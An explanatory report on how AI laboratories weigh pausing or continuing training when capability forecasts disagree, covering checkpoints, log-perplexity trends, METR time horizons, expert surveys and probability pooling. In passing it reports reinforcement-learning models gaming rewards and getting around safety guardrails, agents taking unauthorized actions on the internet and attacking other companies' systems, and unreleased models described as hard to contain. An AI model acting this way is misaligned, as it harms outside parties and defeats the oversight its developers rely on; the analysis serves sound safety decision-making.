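# Deciding whether to pause or continue AI training when capability forecasts disagree

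## The decision a laboratory faces, and the kinds of disagreement behind it

A pause in AI training is a halt to some or all of a model's training that the laboratory intends to lift once stated conditions are met. The idea has circulated since at least 2023, and two laboratories put it into practice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped some of its most advanced training in August. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed with halts and delays of its own.

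Executives have to decide whether to pause or continue training before they know what the finished model will be able to do. They have to rely on capability forecasts, which predict, ideally with probabilities, what a model will be able to do after a given amount of further training or time. These forecasts conflict, often sharply. Waiting for the forecasters to agree amounts to continuing, because training goes on unless someone stops it.

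### How laboratories make a frontier model, and where they can stop

A frontier model is one near the limit of what AI can currently do. It is built on a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is one continuous process of setting those weights, from the first step to their final values.

The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text or other data and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This step repeats an enormous number of times. Nobody writes particular abilities into the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process as training a predictor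 on a very large body of data, and says most other techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. Engineers track progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, such as repairing a broken program, and a grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, names RL as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains and describes a hazard specific to it. More capable systems are better at gaming their rewards, which can include getting around safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. During RL, unlike in pretraining, the model runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage months before anyone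 outside the company sees it.

During both stages the laboratory saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. Engineers can test a checkpoint and resume training from it, so the laboratory can pause a run there, which delays it but preserves the work already done. The tests give the model tasks in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research, and check for deception or disobedience as well as skill. Because RL can bring out abilities that a model fresh from pretraining barely shows, a reassuring result at an early checkpoint is only limited evidence about the finished model.

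A laboratory can decide to stop at several points in this sequence, the earliest being before the run begins. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its makers intend) and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his disclosure. Stopping this early wastes no half-finished work, but there is no model to test yet, so the decision must rest entirely on forecasts and on what the laboratory knows about earlier models.

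A laboratory that stops at a checkpoint has better evidence for its decision, because the model whose capabilities are in dispute is already partly trained. It can also stop between pretraining, which fixes much of the model's raw ability, and reinforcement learning (RL), which gives it practice at acting. Or it can stop during RL while the company's other training continues. Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic did this around the start of September, temporarily halting RL after agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet.

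The last point at which to stop comes after training, before the laboratory uses the new model to build its successor. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait at this point for each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei calls it a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Withholding a model from the public does not replace any of these stops. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

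### The choices

A laboratory has more options than pausing or continuing as planned. It can continue under conditions, such as cutting the model off from the internet and testing it again at the next checkpoint. It can slow down by giving the run fewer chips or leaving more time for testing between stages. It can first train a smaller version with the same methods and data, at a fraction of the cost, and extrapolate from the result, though this helps least when the worry is about abilities that appear only at full size. It can also pause the run with the intention of resuming, or abandon it.

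Much of the public argument blurs slowing with pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that "pacing" means companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it, rather than halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same distinction that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and also announces the six-week delay. That delay is a pause in the sense used here, but it doesn't contradict his position. He rejects a halt to AI development as a whole, whereas Anthropic held back one run at one company, for stated reasons and with a date attached.

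We can compare these choices by their expected value, a concept from decision theory. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A bet with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $50 has an expected value of $60 minus $20, or $40. When one outcome is a catastrophe, even a small probability can dominate the sum, so two people who disagree only about that probability can make opposite choices.

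A step is irreversible when no later decision can restore what it gave up. A laboratory can restart a paused run from a checkpoint, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied. Pausing can also cause irreversible losses. The laboratory may never regain a lead it loses to a rival, and if the pause delays a cure, the deaths in the meantime cannot be undone. Amodei makes this last point from experience, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

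### Four disagreements that look like one

Two executives who disagree about whether to pause training may disagree about how fast capability will grow, how much harm a given capability would cause, whether safeguards will hold, or how to weigh benefit against harm. They often argue as though they disagreed only about the speed of progress.

The newest data on the speed of AI progress suggest that it is accelerating. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Someone who accepts that figure can still doubt how much the faster decline will add to capabilities such as running a cyberattack unaided.

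People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how much harm it will cause. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei grants that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone else could share Amodei's forecast of what next year's agents will be able to do and still expect defenders, who will have the same models, to contain most of the damage.

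Laboratories can also disagree about whether their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI paused some of its work in August after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2, Anthropic had also halted some reinforcement learning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown, but his argument doesn't depend on AI progressing slowly. He argues that every laboratory has both the incentive and the ability to train at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if it does not, as Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

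People who accept that today's safeguards are inadequate still disagree about how long better ones will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international agreement. A six-week delay looks substantial on Amodei's estimate but almost irrelevant on Lifland's.

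People who agree on everything else can still disagree about how to weigh benefit against harm. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He is partly predicting what China will do, but mostly ranking outcomes, with a Chinese lead as the worst. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead judge outcomes by whether people stay in control of the future. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, they give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

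Keeping these disagreements apart helps explain why the person who expects the fastest progress may be the one who wants to stop. Amodei is an example. Amodei says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught us little about the dangers to come. By September 2026, Amodei believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and wanted to slow down. Amodei had been concerned about safety throughout, but the estimate of AI's capability had changed.

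By the same reasoning, a sceptic about capability would oppose a pause, because if the next model will be only slightly better than the last, pausing wastes money and time and prevents no harm. So the executive most impressed by the technology may vote to halt a training run while the least impressed votes to continue. But a forecast of fast progress does not settle the vote by itself. As Bessent's remark shows, if the technology is about to become decisive, the fear of coming second grows along with the fear of an accident. Whether such a forecast favours pausing or continuing depends on the other three judgments.

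A laboratory should therefore find out what its disagreement is about before it pauses to resolve it. More tests on a checkpoint can narrow a dispute about how fast capabilities are advancing, and attempts to break the laboratory's own monitoring can help show whether safeguards will hold. Neither will do much to resolve a disagreement between two executives about how bad it would be to fall behind China.

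### The disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic

These arguments became public in the second half of 2026 through signed statements and unnamed sources. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At an all-staff meeting in September, Altman spoke about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

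Some of the dissent at Anthropic was public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism. At OpenAI, researchers and other employees say staff pressure helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. OpenAI fired three employees on October 1. Curi presents the firings as a sign of the limits on dissent, while the company said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

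The sharpest claims came on November 24, when Mills cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Both groups assume the models are powerful and disagree about safeguards, so a better capability forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

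OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining. Amodei's essay six days later gave the length of that delay and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. These replies are about what the companies will do, so the claim about containment still rests on the unnamed sources. The two dozen people interviewed are a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, and the most alarmed employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence that a serious faction wants training to stop, but it is not a sound basis for estimating the faction's size.

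Mills also reported that some people at Anthropic had come to believe humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems and need not fight to keep it. Lotz describes that view as hotly contested. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

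## What capability forecasts predict and where they diverge

Disagreement about how fast capability will grow is easier to check against data than the other disagreements that can lie behind a vote to pause. Forecasters mostly extrapolate log-perplexity, extrapolate the length of tasks that models can complete, follow an index that merges many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), or ask experts. In late 2026 these methods disagreed. Log-perplexity at OpenAI had begun falling much faster, but merged indices showed no matching change, and experts' dates for various kinds of superhuman AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

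### Extrapolating log-perplexity

To measure log-perplexity, an engineer gives the model the beginning of an unseen text and looks up the probability it assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really comes next. The engineer does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In symbols,

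$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position i. A perfect predictor would score 0. On this definition, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

Engineers at a laboratory can forecast this number before an expensive run begins. They train a series of small models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computing power, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to full size. The curve is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error that training can still remove by about the same fraction. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms that the method can forecast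 a model's strength after pretraining.

Outsiders see only finished models, so they plot log-perplexity against time and extend the line. This is less reliable because the trend combines the effects of bigger computers, better data and better algorithms, any of which could stop improving. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computing power.

Outsiders had little data to plot until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, partly to support shared limits on training based on this measure. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics,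 and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, which gives the sevenfold acceleration. The ratio is less certain than it looks because only nine months of data follow the breakpoint. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, also seems to steepen in 2026. The change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while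 OpenAI's was nearly flat.

OpenAI may never have progressed steadily at the old slope of 0.022 a year, which matters for anyone who expects that trend to return. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they were released almost three years apart. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the old slope. That slope is therefore an average of one early drop and a long period of little change.

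The break has two main explanations, which imply different futures. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then cleared the backlog. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had spare computing power for a quick series of larger runs. If the backlog fully explains the break, the steep slope should flatten once it is gone. The other explanation is that AI is now speeding up AI research. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI keeps contributing more of the work, the slope could last or steepen.

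The break could also be partly an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the average in the formula depends on where the cuts fall. But that change came well before 2026, so it cannot easily explain the break. Newer models may also simply train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), tested models with downloadable weights on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and found that scores on the three mixes correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of code matters less, at least for those models.

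### Why log-perplexity does not predict a particular skill

The weakest step in the method is inferring a model's skills from its log-perplexity. A laboratory that could forecast log-perplexity exactly still would not know whether its next model could break into a bank's network.

Log-perplexity can fail to reflect gains in dangerous skills, partly because it averages over every token in the test text, and most tokens have nothing to do with those skills. A model could become much better at predicting the few relevant tokens while its average barely changed.

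Long tasks add another difficulty because small gains in reliability compound. In a simplified case where a task has 100 independent steps and all must succeed, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the task about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 37% of the time. An engineer tracking average reliability would see only a modest improvement, even though a security team would now have to treat an ability that was almost absent as usable.

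Log-perplexity describes the raw model before RL, so it doesn't capture gains from post-training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same log-perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a merged capability index, and much of the gain came from RL. At the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites as the index's trend, that 22-point gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

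Ivanov tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in log-perplexity. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. At an unchanged log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed laboratories. If it does, someone who tracks only log-perplexity will miss about half of the progress there.

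Skills can be matched to levels of log-perplexity after they appear, as Pachocki did with mathematics at 0.76, but predicting the match in advance is harder. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki himself forecasts that something transformative will happen in the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but he does not specify what, and an executive would need to know that to choose safeguards.

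### A forecast that the next model can test

Log-perplexity is still useful for narrowing a dispute, because people who disagree can make definite predictions about it that could prove wrong. Suppose a laboratory has just finished a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 and expects to finish the next one in six months. One leader expects the slope since February 2026 to last, while another expects the earlier slope to return. A third possibility is that both periods belong to one uneven trend. Log-perplexity fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of between 0.05 and 0.06 a year, which is roughly the rate one would expect to continue if gw is right about the backlog.

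| Forecast | Fall per year | Fall in six months | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new slope lasts | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.682 |
| The old slope returns | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.749 |
| The average since 2022 continues | about 0.055 | about 0.03 | about 0.73 |

The two leaders' predictions differ by 0.067, so the next model's result will distinguish between them if the ordinary scatter around a trend is much smaller than that. Suppose the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A measured fall of 0.07 would then be about 70 times as probable on the first leader's forecast as on the second's, and the second leader should concede. A fall of 0.04 would be about twice as probable on the second leader's forecast, which is weak evidence, and the long-run average would fit it better than either forecast.

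Finding out which forecast is right may require the training run that is in dispute. Extrapolating from small models first would give the laboratory much of the answer before it commits to the full run.

Even a clear result would show the leaders only how well the new model predicts text, not how much RL will add or whether the model can run a cyberattack. It wouldn't establish why the slope changed, so the side whose forecast was wrong could accept the measurement and still insist that the model after it will be different. It also would have no bearing on the disputes about harm, safeguards and rivals.

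### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizon is closer to what an executive wants to know, because it comes from tasks that models attempt. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how it is calculated. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. Forecasters plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates, measure how long the horizon takes to double, and extend the trend.

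Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow to

$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 270 \text{ hours,}$$

or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 90 hours.

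The human completion times are a weak point in this method, because METR averages the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace. An error in the doubling time is worse for predicting when a model will reach some level, because it compounds. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but could not test for this bias.

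When the time a task takes humans increases by a given factor, its difficulty for AI doesn't always increase by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly regularly with human time, which is reassuring about extrapolations from today's longer horizons.

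The weakest step in capability forecasts is inferring performance on real work from performance on test tasks. METR's new evaluation also included tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. As expected, models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because RL works best there.

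*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the horizons Naam estimates from index scores are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

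Naam's ratios are rough, because one side of each comparison is an estimate and the two sets of tasks differ. But they are good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. They are less reassuring about safety, because breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, so hacking ability may follow the faster curve even while judgment lags. A leader worried about cyberattacks could reasonably extrapolate from different data than one hoping for an automated researcher.

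### Indices that merge benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. Indices that combine benchmarks avoid this problem by linking easy tests to hard ones. The research group Epoch AI gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts them all together until a simple curve best fits the known results. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, for example. Forecasters extend the line through the best scores to predict future ones.

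The scale is the weak step here. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the model's assumptions determine the size of a point. If someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, they have moved up two equal steps on such a scale, but their mathematical ability has not necessarily grown by equal amounts. Capability may therefore be accelerating even when the index rises in a straight line, and a bend in the index may exaggerate an acceleration. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to any particular skill.

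Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated can also depend on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four metrics around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not trained models for such conditions.

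Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's log-perplexity. METR researchers suggest, in a research note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress on that skill can raise test scores while log-perplexity stays the same, which would explain why capability climbed through 2024 and 2025 although OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. But a laboratory can't use this explanation to predict what comes next. The index may continue in a straight line if gains from RL are tailing off as pretraining recovers, and it should bend upward if both improve together.

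A similar disagreement concerns why Anthropic's progress sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation. OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may just have had the same one-time speedup from large-scale RL a year later.

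This disagreement matters a lot because a one-time gain would leave progress faster but steady, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make progress accelerate repeatedly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in response to METR's estimate. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

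### Asking experts

Forecasters answering a survey can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a chip shortage or a change in the law. The organizers write questions with clear conditions for what counts as a yes, recruit forecasters, collect their probabilities or dates, and usually publish the median. This last step is the weakest because a median makes a divided group look as if it agrees on a moderate forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for the other half. A laboratory that consults only one expert can learn how unsure that expert is, but not how much experts disagree.

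The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, allows a direct comparison between a panel's forecasts and METR's trend. The panel predicted when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at predicting world events) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the panel was surveyed in April and May, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's horizon at 50% success has been doing, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

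The experts' forecasts for 2026 and 2030 together imply a sharp slowdown. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every six or seven months. Progress would then have to slow to about one doubling every three years to reach eight hours only in 2030. Many of the experts may expect that, or they may have followed the trend when answering about 2026 and judged what sounded reasonable when answering about 2030.

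The panel gave far later dates for a much broader milestone, AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates don't flatly contradict Lifland and colleagues, whose superhuman researcher needs to excel at only one occupation. But anyone who thinks such a researcher would rapidly speed up everything else will find a two-decade gap hard to believe.

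*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how much further progress they expected. Staff see unreleased models, which makes their forecasts better informed, but their forecasts may also be biased because they chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be transformative.

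In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, the economic benefits of the next model will arrive gradually, and society would lose less from a short delay than the model's capabilities suggest. The argument is less reassuring about accidents during training, because an agent that gets out of its test environment could have effects before any organization adopts it.

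### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI forecasts have erred in both directions, and recent forecasts of technical progress have often been too cautious. On January 14, 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra judged the software engineering predictions already much too conservative. Cotra had studied AI progress closely for years, so inattention does not explain the error.

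Murphy and colleagues' panel made a similar error about mathematics. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. By November 2026, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The forecast did tolerably on the usual measure, the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. It scored 0.16, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. The timing was much further off, since spreading the 60% evenly over the fifteen years to 2040 gives each year a chance of about 4%.

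Trend lines have the same problem. Someone who extended OpenAI's old slope in February 2026 would have expected log-perplexity to fall by less than 0.02 over the next nine months. It fell by about 0.12 on METR's fit, so the forecast would have been off by roughly 0.10, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated AI progress on one measure and underestimated it on another. Naam calculates that its projected time horizons at 80% success were more than 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Yet Lifland and colleagues, who include some of the scenario's authors, calculate from METR's estimate that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic is about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both findings can be true, because AI may still fail at many ordinary research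 tasks while helping researchers enough on others to speed up their work overall.

Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when prominent forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can). They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only one moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved their date earlier again. A laboratory that relaxed its plans in late 2025 because forecasters had moved their dates later would have done so just before OpenAI's log-perplexity began its steepest recorded fall.

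## Turning conflicting probabilities into one choice

Leaders who cannot reconcile their forecasts in time must still either continue a training run or stop it. Suppose continuing brings a gain of 100 if the laboratory's safeguards hold and a loss of 1,000 if the model becomes too capable for them, while stopping brings 0. These values can be in any unit that counts harm to outsiders as well as to the laboratory. One leader, the optimist, puts the chance of the loss at 2%, and another, the pessimist, puts it at 30%. They agree on the size of the gain and the loss, and they have no time for more tests.

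If p is the probability of the bad case, the expected value of continuing is

$$V = 100(1-p) - 1{,}000p = 100 - 1{,}100p$$

Continuing is therefore worth 78 to the optimist and −230 to the pessimist. Setting V to zero gives the break-even probability, at which continuing and stopping have equal expected value:

$$p^* = \frac{100}{100 + 1{,}000} \approx 9.1\%$$

The leaders need to agree only on whether the probability is above or below 9.1%, not on its exact value. A colleague who estimated the risk at 8%, four times the optimist's figure, would still vote to continue. One who estimated 11% would vote to stop, even though 11% is much closer to 8% than the optimist's figure is.

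### Two ways of averaging

An obvious compromise is to average the two probabilities. Statisticians call this pooling, and the ordinary weighted average is linear pooling:

$$p_{\text{lin}} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2$$

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights the pooled probability is 16%, continuing is worth −76, and the laboratory should stop.

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. It takes a geometric mean of the leaders' probabilities for the bad case, does the same for the good case, and rescales the two results so that they add up to 1:

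$$p_{\text{log}} = \frac{p_1^{w_1}p_2^{w_2}}{p_1^{w_1}p_2^{w_2} + (1-p_1)^{w_1}(1-p_2)^{w_2}}$$

With equal weights, the two means are about 0.0775 and 0.8283, which gives a pooled probability of about 8.6%. Continuing is now worth about +6, so the laboratory should continue. Changing the averaging rule has reversed the decision, even though the beliefs and stakes are the same as before.

The rules differ because linear pooling works in percentage points and logarithmic pooling works in ratios. If the optimist had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the linear average would have fallen only from 16% to 15%, while the logarithmic one would have fallen from 8.6% to 0.9%. An overconfident leader, or one who exaggerates to win, can therefore distort the result much more under logarithmic pooling. If one leader said exactly zero, the pooled probability would also be zero, even if the other leader's forecast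 was high.

A result of +6 is also a weak reason to risk 1,000. If the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to 53%, the logarithmic rule favours stopping too. The linear result is much less sensitive to the weights and would reverse only if the optimist's weight rose to about 75%.

### When each rule is defensible

The main argument for linear pooling is that it is fair. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a proof that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that meets two conditions: the group adopts any probabilities that all its members share, and its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities members assign to that event. The second condition prevents anyone from shifting the result on one question by adding others to the agenda. But Dietrich and List conclude that these merits are procedural, and that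 linear pooling has no good justification as a way of getting closer to the truth.

Linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether the leaders update on new evidence before or after they pool. Suppose a reassuring test result is half as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will hold. If the leaders pool first and then update the pooled 16%, they get 8.7%, and continuing is worth about +4. If they each update first and then average, they get 9.3%, and continuing is worth about −3. Someone who controlled when the leaders saw the result could therefore determine whether training continues. Logarithmic pooling gives 4.5% in either order.

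Dietrich and List defend logarithmic pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Two executives who have read and discussed the same test reports are roughly in this position. If the executives have different evidence, any kind of averaging can give the wrong probability. Suppose several experts each have independent evidence that raises their probability for some event to 90%. Their combined evidence is stronger than any one expert's, so the group's probability should be above 90%.

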